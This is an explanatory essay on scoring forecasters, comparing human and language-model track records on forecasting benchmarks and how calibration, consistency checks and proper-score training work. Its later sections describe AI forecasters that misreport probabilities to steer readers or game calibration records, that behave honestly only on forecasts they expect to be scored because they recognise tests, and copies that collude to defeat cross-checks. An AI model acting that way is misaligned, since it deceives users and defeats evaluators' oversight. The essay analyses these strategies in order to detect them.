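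A forecaster may also gain from what readers do, like the one that knew the 300 event days in advance and steered a reader who acted on forecasts of 50% or more. Each 50% forecast on a day without the event adds 0.25 to the forecaster's total squared error. If only the Brier score constrains the forecaster, and it values each extra action by the reader at more than 0.25, its best strategy is to forecast 100% on the 300 event days and 50% on the other 700, so that the reader acts every day. Its Brier score is then 0.175, better than the base-rate forecaster's 0.21. But the event never follows a 50% forecast, so the ECE is 0.35, and a calibration check would expose the forecaster.

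## Track records of people and language models

The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared predictions by political and economic pundits with what happened. Foster and Vohra quote his figures for ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% probabilities to rosy scenarios, such as a Dow Jones index of 36,000 or a tranquil Middle East, which occurred 15% of the time. Pessimists gave 70% probabilities to bleak ones, such as the disintegration of Canada or India, which occurred 12% of the time. If every forecast had equaled its group's average, the Brier scores would be 0.38 for the optimists and 0.44 for the pessimists. Both groups would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

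Some public forecasters are much better calibrated. In June 2019 FiveThirtyEight, a website known for its election and sports forecasts, published a check of its past forecasts. Its 10% group contained 107,962 forecasts, and the events happened 9% of the time. Foster and Hart reproduce the plot from this check and remark that it is unsurprising to see good calibration so often, because it is very easy to achieve. They add that miscalibration is one of the most embarrassing mistakes a statistician can make, since simply rescaling the forecasts would have removed it.

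Tetlock's pundits show how much the ease of calibration depends on feedback. A sports forecaster sees thousands of results a year and can use them to adjust later forecasts, while a pundit forecasting ten years ahead has no results to learn from until the decade is over. Foster and Hart's remark applies to forecasters who get quick results and keep track of them.

The best-known successful human forecasters are the "superforecasters", the most accurate volunteers in the Good Judgment Project research programme. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cites typical Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for them and an ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that calibration error makes up very little of their Brier score, because gaps of that size would give a calibration score of only about 0.001 to 0.003.

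Their resolution is harder to determine because it depends on the questions. If half of the questions resolve yes, a Brier score between 0.15 and 0.20 implies a resolution between about 0.05 and 0.10, which is substantial. If only one in five resolves yes, a Brier score of 0.15 implies a resolution of only about 0.01, so the forecasts add almost nothing to the base rate. A forecaster can have a good ECE in either case.

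The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, deliberately miscalibrated its rain forecasts. J. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim compared the forecasts with the weather and found that they overstated small chances of rain. A likely reason is that viewers resent getting wet after a low forecast more than carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Suppose a broadcaster says 20% whenever it believes 5%, and it rains on 5% of those days. Its ECE on those days is 0.15, and its Brier score is 0.07 instead of 0.0475. A calibration check would detect the error but not whether it was deliberate.

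### How researchers test language models

Evaluators of language models have to make sure that the answers aren't already available to the model, for example by asking about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, launched in 2024, is a running collection of open questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public data sets. Its organisers score models and people as the answers arrive. Nel reports that expert human forecasters significantly outperformed the best models in the original study, but that study tested the models of 2024.

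Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, analysed 8,556 questions from 30 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and June 2026, with outcomes up to September 2026. Some questions combine two events, such as rain in two cities, and split into several yes-or-no parts, for a total of 22,162 parts. Peng and colleagues kept 70 forecasters, most of them different models, and arranged them into 16 overlapping groups. All the forecasters in a group had answered the same set of at least 1,000 parts.

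Nel's test, KalshiBench, uses 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All resolved in October or November 2025, after the training data of the five tested models ended, and 40% resolved yes. Nel gave each model the question and its resolution rules, asked for a yes-or-no answer and a probability of yes, and told the model to be calibrated.

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so some researchers ask about the recent past instead and hide everything published after a chosen date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) introduced FABench, a test of this kind with 287 questions in nine fields, including company earnings, central-bank decisions, elections and film openings. The models had to forecast as if it were 1 July 2026. In the standard setting they could search an archive of 20 million news pages saved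 before that date, as well as web pages that had passed a check for later information.

### Scores against the base rate and the market

Wang and colleagues report a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so higher is better. The table shows their results converted back to Brier scores. Of the 287 questions, 62% resolved yes, so a forecaster that always forecast 62% would have a Brier score of 0.236.

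| Model | Brier score without search | Brier score with search | Skill score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 | 22% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 | 1% |

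Searching improved every model. The gain correlated more strongly with the number of pages a model read than with how well it forecast without search. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained little. Developers had trained two other models to give calibrated probabilities. Those models didn't search, and they scored 0.245 and 0.260, worse than forecasting the base rate.

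If the questions are independent, the best models' lead over the base rate is too large to be luck. GPT-6 Astra's lead of 0.063 on 287 questions is about five standard errors. The true number of standard errors is smaller, because 77 of the questions concern finance, and companies and markets tend to rise and fall together.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models with prices on the prediction market Polymarket just before 1 July, for the 54 questions with a matching contract. With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 index points below the market and 2.7 above it. Without search, every model scored worse than the market. Earlier studies had found that models did worse than busy markets, so matching the market would be a notable result.

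But 54 questions are too few to establish parity. By the formula for comparing two forecasters, a model with the true probabilities would have to differ from the market by about 23 percentage points on a typical question to score two standard errors better. The largest lead, 2.7 index points, is a Brier score difference of only about 0.02, less than half the difference needed. The market was also not always a strong benchmark, since the median contract taken directly from Polymarket had only about $10,400 in trading.

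### Reading the KalshiBench results

The forecasts Nel tested were much worse. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the 0.24 that a constant forecast of 40% would have scored, and Nel concluded that the models were systematically overconfident. The last two columns of the table, counted from Nel's detailed results, suggest another explanation for part of this.

| Model | Correct answers | Brier score | Skill score | ECE | "No" answers | Probabilities of yes below 50% |
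|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 6% | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −41% | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −44% | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −45% | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.433 | −80% | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |

A model that answers "no" should give a probability of yes below 50%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It probably stated its confidence in its own answer, so "no, 95%" meant a 5% chance of yes, but the scoring treated it as a 95% chance. Three other models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. Only Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction almost every time, and it has by far the best scores.

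If GPT-5.2's numbers were confidence in its own answers, it was still overconfident. Its confidence averaged 80% and 65% of its answers were correct, which implies an ECE of at least 0.15. When its confidence was above 90%, it was wrong 28% of the time. But 0.15 is far below 0.395 and close to Claude Opus 4.5's 0.120. Nel inferred from the gap between these two models that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, which is doubtful because the answer format could account for most of the gap.

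Claude Opus 4.5's lead over the base rate is also uncertain. It is 0.013, with a standard error of about 0.014 on 300 independent questions, so it could easily be luck.

ECE and the Brier score rank the five models identically. Both scores mostly reflect a large error in the labels, and the misread answers probably caused much of that error. Ranking the models by their share of correct answers puts DeepSeek V3.2 last instead of second.

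### Where ECE and the Brier score disagree

The two scores diverge when forecasts differ more in how well they sort events. Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. In each group, they picked the model with the best Brier score, paired up the others, and combined each pair's forecasts as a weighted sum. They chose the weights that minimised the Brier score on half of the data and evaluated the combined forecasts on the other half.

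Of the 1,121 pairs, 315 matched or beat the best single model on the Brier score, but 772 did so on ECE. At least 457 pairs, about two in five, would therefore have ranked level with or above the best model on ECE despite having a worse Brier score. The mismatch was similar when the two forecasts were simply averaged, with 70 pairs matching or beating the best model on the Brier score and 271 on ECE.

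Part of the reason is that the weights need not add up to 1. In one group, the best pair weighted Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.59 and Llama 3 70B at 0.07, so the combined forecast could never exceed 67%. Such weights lower forecasts that are too high, which improves calibration without adding information. This pair also had a better Brier score than the best single model, 0.141 against 0.168.

To test whether rescaling could explain the gains from combining models, Peng and colleagues rescaled each weaker model separately. The best rescaled model matched the best single model's Brier score in 7 of the 16 groups and matched the best pair's in only 2. Combining models therefore seems to add information that rescaling doesn't. The comparison somewhat favors the pairs, because the researchers picked the best of many pairs after seeing the test results.

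The two scores also differ because Peng and colleagues give each question equal weight in the Brier score but each part of a question equal weight in ECE. A four-part question about two cities therefore counts four times as much in ECE as a one-part question.

In FABench, searching improved the Brier score of Qwen3.6-35B from 0.247 to 0.233 but worsened its ECE from 0.125 to 0.139. Someone choosing by ECE would turn search off for this model. Search improved both scores for the other seven models.

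Wang and colleagues also point to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose Brier scores differ by only 0.008 although their ECEs are 0.110 and 0.058. Moving the forecasts in each bin by that bin's calibration gap would lower the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE, which is 0.012 for Opus 5.5 and 0.003 for Astra. These minimum reductions differ by about as much as the two Brier scores do, so the models may sort events equally well.

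Astra's ECE is also about as low as anyone could expect, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 287 forecasts evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance alone. Hedging can't explain the result, because Wang and colleagues asked every question as of the same date and gave no outcomes between questions.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found a disagreement in biology. They gave models the results of up to 16 related experiments and asked for the probability that a hidden experiment had supported a hypothesis, such as that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cancer cell. Half of the hypotheses were true, and a constant forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

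Given a true and a false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the true one higher about 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 about 75%. Yet neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, the score from always answering 50%. Both were poorly calibrated because the probabilities they gave were too low.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller model in several ways on the same kind of task. The version with the best Brier score, 0.177, had a calibration error of 0.066 on a smooth measure related to ECE. Versions that output their probabilities in words had about half that error, 0.032, but a worse Brier score, so ranking by calibration would not have put the most accurate version first.

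### Leaked answers

A test on past events measures forecasting only if the model can't find out what happened. Suppose forecaster A gives 30% to each of 1,000 questions, 300 of which resolve yes. It then comes across the answers to 200 of them, 60 of which are yes, and changes those forecasts to 0% or 100%. Its ECE remains zero, but its Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.168, giving it a skill score of 20% that comes entirely from the answers it found.

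Leaked outcomes can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a model gives 95% to 40 events and only 28 of them happen, a gap of 25 percentage points. If it also gives 95% to 40 events whose outcomes had leaked to it, all of which happened, then 68 of the 80 events happen and the gap shrinks to 10 points. An evaluator who saw only the combined record would put too much trust in the model's 95% forecasts of future events.

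Answers can leak in several ways. A model may have read about the event in its training data. An old web page may contain an updated paragraph or a sidebar of newer headlines. Search rankings can also reveal the answer without showing any later text, because pages that became prominent after an event rise in the results. Wang and colleagues describe a test whose search tool orders results by today's Google ranking, which its developers acknowledge as a possible leak.

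The questions can also contain clues to the answer. Some researchers generate questions from news articles that report the outcome. In one such collection, OpenForesight, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing.

Attempts to prevent leaks can introduce bias. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Agentic Time Machine, whose filter uses the question and the true answer to decide which pages the model may see. It once withheld a legitimate award prediction, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction matched the result. Removing correct predictions makes forecasting harder than it really was.

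In FABench, the program that screens web pages receives neither the question nor the answer and checks only whether the text was public before 1 July. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 page views. Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again with more effort, and it found later information in 14 pages that it had let through the first time.

The news archive provides a stronger check because it contains only pages saved before 1 July. Models improved about four fifths as much when they searched only the archive as when they searched both the archive and the web. Leaks through the web could therefore account for only a small part of the gain.

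The archive check doesn't cover what models remember from training. Wang and colleagues conclude that no model seems to have known the outcomes, because none had a Brier score better than 0.202 without search. That score rules out a model remembering most of the outcomes, but a forecaster that knew one answer in seven and otherwise stated the base rate would also score 0.202. Claude Opus 5.5, which had this score, has a stated training cutoff of June 2026, so it probably learned few if any of the outcomes. The developers of some other models don't state a cutoff, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate it.

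### Which questions end up in the test

Two fair tests can give the same forecaster very different scores. Before the July release, Wang and colleagues built two sets of questions dated March 2026. In one, 22% of the questions resolved yes, and always forecasting that rate gives a Brier score of 0.173. In the other, 63% resolved yes, and always forecasting that rate gives 0.233. On the first set, a forecaster that knew only the base rate would therefore match GPT-6 Astra's score on the July questions, which was the best of any model.

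ECE also depends on the share of questions that resolve yes. A forecaster that said 60% to every question would have an ECE of 0.02 on the July questions and 0.38 on the March set, where few answers were yes.

ForecastBench shows the same effect within a single benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, has a Brier score of 0.153 on one group of questions and 0.179 on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, scored 0.155 on a group where it beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models answered different questions, so the closeness of 0.153 and 0.155 doesn't show that forecasting made no progress in over a year.

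Scores also depend on the subject. Peng and colleagues formed separate groups for politics and finance. The best single model's Brier score was between 0.075 and 0.111 in the politics groups and between 0.210 and 0.247 in the finance groups, close to the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. A benchmark with more finance questions will tend to make forecasters look worse.

Scoring only the questions that have already resolved can make an honest forecaster look badly calibrated. For example, a forecaster might correctly give each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening between 1 July and 31 December. If the events that do happen are spread evenly over the six months, about 15 will have happened by the end of September. Those questions will have resolved yes, while the other 85 or so will still be open because the events could yet occur. The forecaster's record will then consist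 of about 15 forecasts of 30%, all for events that happened.

FABench is partly open to this bias because its questions have deadlines up to 184 days after 1 July, but it includes only those settled by mid-September. The effect is probably small among the questions written for the test, since Wang and colleagues left out only seven of the 292 candidates because they were unresolved.

Evaluators can also favour questions with easy answers. Wang and colleagues describe Hindcast, a test that keeps a Polymarket question only if Reddit posts made before the market closed strongly supported the side that later won. A model that repeats the majority view on Reddit will look skilful on these questions, and its confidence will look justified, but it might do badly on the ones Hindcast leaves out, where Reddit was wrong or undecided.

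Forecasters can change the mix of questions they are scored on by refusing to answer some. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some FABench questions, mostly political ones, in some runs, and Wang and colleagues scored each run only on the questions the model answered. A forecaster that skips the questions it finds hardest will usually improve its Brier score, but its ECE may not improve, and gets worse if the skipped forecasts were better calibrated than the rest.

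### What a record reveals about the forecaster

A bad track record can show that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong even when we don't know how the forecaster chose them, as when a pundit's 65% forecasts come true 15% of the time. In KalshiBench, answers given with more than 90% confidence were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time, depending on the model. This result doesn't depend on how Nel's scoring treated the probabilities of yes, because it compares each model's confidence with whether its answer was right.

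Individual failures can also show where the forecasts go wrong. Wang and colleagues found 76 questions, about a quarter of FABench, on which the models on average scored worse than a constant 50% forecast, both with and without search. One was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave this a 72% to 99% chance, in line with published industry forecasts, but the film earned $43.1 million. The models had retrieved the consensus, which was wrong, and those that also found dissenting forecasts treated them as unlikely.

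Search can also mislead. On 11 questions, the average forecast was better than a constant 50% without search and worse with it. For a planned Indian space launch, some models gave more weight to a launch window reported on social media than to a newer official statement that the launch would come later. On 41 other questions, search had the opposite effect. Without search, the models gave a 60% to 83% chance that South Korea's central bank would hold its interest rate in July. After reading about the committee's split vote and the governor's guidance, none gave more than 30%, and the bank raised the rate.

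A track record doesn't show why a forecaster was miscalibrated. Nel suggests that training on human feedback may reward confident-sounding answers, and that a long chain of reasoning may reinforce a model's first guess. A model may also misunderstand which probability to report. Any of these would make its forecasts too high, and the Weather Channel's forecasts were too high for a different reason. Distinguishing these causes takes an experiment, such as repeating the questions with a clearer instruction, or evidence from inside the organisation.

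Good scores don't show a forecaster's motives either. GPT-6 Astra's skill score of 27% shows that its forecasts are informative, but not whether the model withheld information.

A record on one set of questions also does not guarantee similar results on another. In FABench, the models' average Brier score with search was about 0.14 on health questions and 0.26 on culture questions, so the overall score is not a good guide to either. Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third. Its probabilities stayed calibrated, but it largely lost the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Depending on the area, it kept 26% to 70% of its performance on the Brier score.

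## Which evaluation regimes constrain an AI forecaster

An evaluator can make some kinds of bluffing and misreporting harder by choosing which data to collect and what to compare them with. The table compares five forecasters under five evaluation methods. Each forecaster predicts yes-or-no events, about 30% of which happen.

The base-rate forecaster says 30% every time. The hedger knows nothing about the events and picks numbers that offset its past errors, as in Foster and Hart's procedure. The three experts have the same information. The honest expert reports its beliefs. The balancing expert sometimes misreports its beliefs to cancel chance errors in its calibration record. The steering expert says 50% on some days when it knows the event won't happen, to get a reader to act.

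A forecaster passes a calibration check if its expected calibration error (ECE) is no larger than chance would explain. An evaluator with no baseline for a Brier score might use 0.25 as the pass mark, since anyone can get that by always forecasting 50%. Consistency checks test whether forecasts on linked questions obey the laws of probability, for example whether the chances of rain and no rain add up to 100%.

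| Forecaster | Calibration plot on a fixed batch | Calibration tracked online with feedback | Brier score alone | Brier score against the base rate, the market or equally informed rivals | Consistency checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Passes, because 30% of the events happen | Passes while the base rate stays the same | Passes with 0.21 | Fails, because its skill score is zero | Passes if it says 70% for each opposite |
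| Hedger | Usually fails, because it has no past errors to offset | Passes in the long run, whatever happens | Passes with about 0.22 | Fails, because its random variation makes it worse than the base rate | Usually fails, because it picks each number separately |
| Honest expert | Passes if events are mostly independent and forecasts repeat or share bins | Passes, apart from chance errors | Passes with 0.21 or less on average | Beats the base rate, ties with equal rivals, beats the market only if it knows more | Passes if its beliefs are consistent |
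| Balancing expert | Passes, though with no outcomes to balance it can only pool its forecasts | Passes with a lower error than the honest expert | Passes with a slightly worse score than the honest expert | Beats the base rate, but loses slightly to an honest rival | Passes if it changes linked forecasts together |
| Steering expert | Passes, because the event follows half of its 50% forecasts | Passes for the same reason | Passes with 0.15 in the earlier example | Beats the base rate, but loses clearly to an honest rival | Passes, because an honest forecaster who knew less could say the same |

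Comparing forecasts with the base rate exposes the two forecasters that have no information beyond it. The balancing and steering experts both pass that test, and only an honest rival with the same information exposes them. A market price can serve as that rival only if the traders know about as much as the expert. If they know more, even an honest expert will lose to the market, so losing isn't a sign of dishonesty.

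An evaluator could give an AI forecaster an equally informed rival by running a second copy of the same model on the same evidence. But if both copies have the same motive to steer, they will make the same forecasts and get the same score. Collusion defeats cross-calibration in the same way.

### Checking linked questions against each other

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests models on ten rules that forecasts on related questions should satisfy. For example, a paraphrased question should get the same probability as the original. If one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely. The probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. An evaluator can apply these rules as soon as the model makes its forecasts, without knowing any outcomes.

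Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it will stay dry. The two add up to 110%. If the forecaster treats its probabilities as fair prices, a bettor can sell it two tickets: for 50 cents, one that pays $1 if it rains, and for 60 cents, one that pays $1 if it stays dry. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster can be exploited this way exactly when no probability distribution fits its forecasts.

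Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee in a market with logarithmic payoffs. If the forecaster says f for an event and g for its opposite, the profit is

$$-2\ln\Bigl(\sqrt{f(1-g)}+\sqrt{(1-f)\,g}\Bigr).$$

This measure is zero when f and g, the forecasts for a statement and its negation, add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and the researchers use that value as the threshold for failing. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of the negation pairs in one set of questions and 52% in another.

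When forecasts break a rule about sums, moving them to the nearest consistent forecasts always improves their combined Brier score, but often not by much. Suppose the forecaster changes its forecasts from 50% for rain and 60% for dry weather to 45% and 55%. The sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.61 to 0.605 if it rains, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it stays dry. This improves the score by 0.0025 per question, compared with 0.04 from knowing which half of the 1,000 questions had a 10% chance and which had a 50% chance.

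A consistent forecaster can also be completely uninformed. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes three consistency checks, including paraphrase and negation. By their definitions it actually passes seven of the ten, and fails only those where probabilities have to be multiplied or the chances of separate events have to add up. It can pass those too by treating every basic question as an independent coin toss, and so saying 25% for "A and B", 75% for "A or B" and 50% for "B given A". Its forecasts then fit a valid probability distribution, but its Brier score on the basic questions is still 0.25.

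An informed forecaster can fail the negation check. One that assigns 90% to events that happen and 20% to their opposites has an excellent Brier score of 0.025, but it fails because the two probabilities add up to 110%.

### How consistent language models are

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for the best Dutch book against all of a model's forecasts at once. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the chance that the next return would fall in various ranges. In one case, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either one. The first two add up to only 78.33%, so a bettor who bought a third of a unit of each and sold a third of a unit of the last would make a sure profit of about 0.011.

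The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that consistency is different from accuracy, since a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

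GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost vanished when a single prompt asked about all 14 ranges. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves with separate users therefore has to ask linked questions in separate sessions. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", increased the inconsistency, in the worst case about tenfold.

Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation depended on the consistency rule. For the rule that multiplies the chance of A by the chance of B given A, it was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. For negation it was 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the correlation arises because stronger models do better at both, as the error rate on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets.

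Making a given model more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answers related questions and adjusts its answers until no bettor could profit from them. This made it more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. They warn that a model trained for consistency might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes this kind of training, with bounded Dutch books as the objective.

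Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by training for consistency and accuracy together. They took forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with web search for ForecastBench questions and generated linked questions for each. A smaller model then read all the forecasts in a group of linked questions, with the reasoning behind them, and revised them. Its training target combined the Brier score, the inconsistencies and the distance from the original forecasts.

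| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about sums |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Recalibration (Platt scaling) | +1.7% | +28% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The last row shows that forecasts can become perfectly consistent but less accurate. Yuan and colleagues illustrate why consistency alone is a weak guide with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, but the rules don't show which. When the researchers withheld GPT-5.1's reasoning from the trained model, the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%, so most of the gain depended on the evidence behind the numbers.

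### Training models on proper scores

A proper score can also serve as the reward in training. The model forecasts an event whose outcome is known to the trainers but not to the model, and training makes answers with better scores more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the negative Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, and later also on 100,000 generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven runs of the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model. ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.062. The market still did much better, with a Brier score of 0.151 and an ECE of 0.043.

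The training algorithm can undo the incentive that a proper score provides. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model's two sampled answers are 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the answer of 100% scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, that answer scores worse by 0.19. On average, the honest answer of 90% is ahead by 0.01. But the standard GRPO algorithm divides the rewards for each question by their spread, so a gain of 0.01 counts as much as a loss of 0.19. The answer of 100% then gets the higher reward nine times out of ten, and the model learns to exaggerate. With standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division.

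Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper scores and tested it on 965 later questions. The last column of the table shows how often a model gave a question that resolved yes a higher probability than one that resolved no.

| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
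| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8), stricter at low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8), stricter near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

About 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so always forecasting that rate would earn a Brier score of 0.204. Relative to that baseline, training with the Brier score as the reward raised the model's skill score from about 9% to 19%. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by between 13% and 61% under every reward, while the model's ability to rank questions by likelihood improved only slightly. The differences between the better rewards may be due to chance, since the main comparison used one training run for each.

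Neither paper reports resolution, but the figures allow a rough estimate. If the gaps between forecasts and frequencies were the same size in every bin, the calibration score would be the square of the ECE. For the model trained on the Brier score in 2026, it would have fallen from 0.012 to 0.003. That is about two fifths of the total improvement of 0.021, and the remaining three fifths would be better resolution. The same estimate for the 2025 model attributes only about a sixth of its improvement to calibration. (Averaging seven runs also helped that model.)

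Training on calibration alone would not reward better resolution. Forecaster C, whose forecasts were ten points too high, could reach an ECE of zero either by correcting them or by saying 30% every time, but correcting them would give the better Brier score, by 0.04. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned calibration errors can reward a model for always forecasting the average of its data set. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports ECE but, for the same reason, never uses it to choose between methods.

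A target that doesn't reward informative forecasts may also discourage a model from looking for information. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to update their forecasts over a series of dates, notes that a model can raise its Brier reward by finding relevant information or by turning it into better probabilities; only turning it into better probabilities helps with calibration.

When a model chooses its own answer and then states its confidence, even a proper score can reward wrong answers given with no confidence. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model trained with a logarithmic reward learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. Its ECE was 0.00, and it got nothing right. A model trained with a Brier reward was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. A forecaster asked whether a particular event will happen can't choose an answer that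 is sure to be wrong, because the question fixes the event.

These comparisons don't settle how much proper-score training adds to ordinary recalibration. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for an experiment that compares the two with the same model, data and computing budget. Wang and colleagues' test included two models that their developers had trained to give calibrated probabilities, but it doesn't settle the question either. Those models had no access to search, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that the details of the training objective for one of them, Jev, are not public.

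### Questions that resolve too late or never

Proper scores need outcomes, but some of the most important forecasts won't resolve for decades, and others never will. For example, nobody can score a forecast of how likely a recession would be under a certain tax if the government never introduces that tax.

Rare events cause a similar problem even when they resolve on time. Suppose a forecaster says 0.1% for disasters that have a 1% chance. By the formula used earlier, the expected gap between its Brier score and a correct forecaster's would reach two standard errors after about 2,000 independent forecasts. For a risk that is forecast once a year, that would take about 2,000 years.

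Consistency checks still work on long-range forecasts because they need no outcomes. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit from betting against its forecasts was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day, so the model's long-range forecasts contradict each other more often. But a forecaster with no idea about the distant future could pass every check by treating it as a series of coin tosses.

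An evaluator can also use a forecaster's record on short-term questions as indirect evidence. This assumes that the skill carries over, but it may not, since the biology models lost much of their accuracy in an unfamiliar area.

### Forecasts that the model doesn't expect anyone to score

A score affects only the forecasts that a forecaster expects someone to score. If the steering expert thinks a forecast has a one in ten chance of counting, its expected penalty for a 50% forecast on a day without the event falls from 0.25 to 0.025, and a much smaller gain is enough to make it steer. An evaluator can restore the expected penalty by multiplying the actual penalty by ten, provided the forecaster can't predict which forecasts will count. If it can, it will report honestly on those and steer on the rest, and the scored forecasts will show no sign of steering.

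Forecasting tests are easy to recognise. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that its estimate would be evaluated by its accuracy, for example by the Brier score, and Nel told models to be calibrated. Test questions also come with formal resolution criteria, which people rarely include when they ask a chatbot whether to worry about a strike next month.

Models can often recognise other kinds of test too. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This result is about 2025 models, and it doesn't show that any model changes its forecasts when it recognises a test.

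Forecasts may differ between tests and ordinary use without any such intention. For example, users write irrelevant remarks like those in Andrews and Sarkar, which test questions leave out. An evaluator can reduce both problems by scoring the forecasts a model gave real users, once the events have resolved, instead of asking test questions. The sample would still leave out forecasts that resolve too late or never.

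### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that honesty gives the best expected Brier score assumes that the chance of the event doesn't depend on the forecast. Suppose a widely read model forecasts whether a bank will fail, and depositors react so that a forecast of q makes the chance of failure 0.1 + 0.8q. A forecast of 0% then leaves a 10% chance, and a forecast of 100% raises it to 90%. Only a forecast of 50% matches the chance it brings about, but its expected Brier score is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1 expected from forecasting 0% or 100%.

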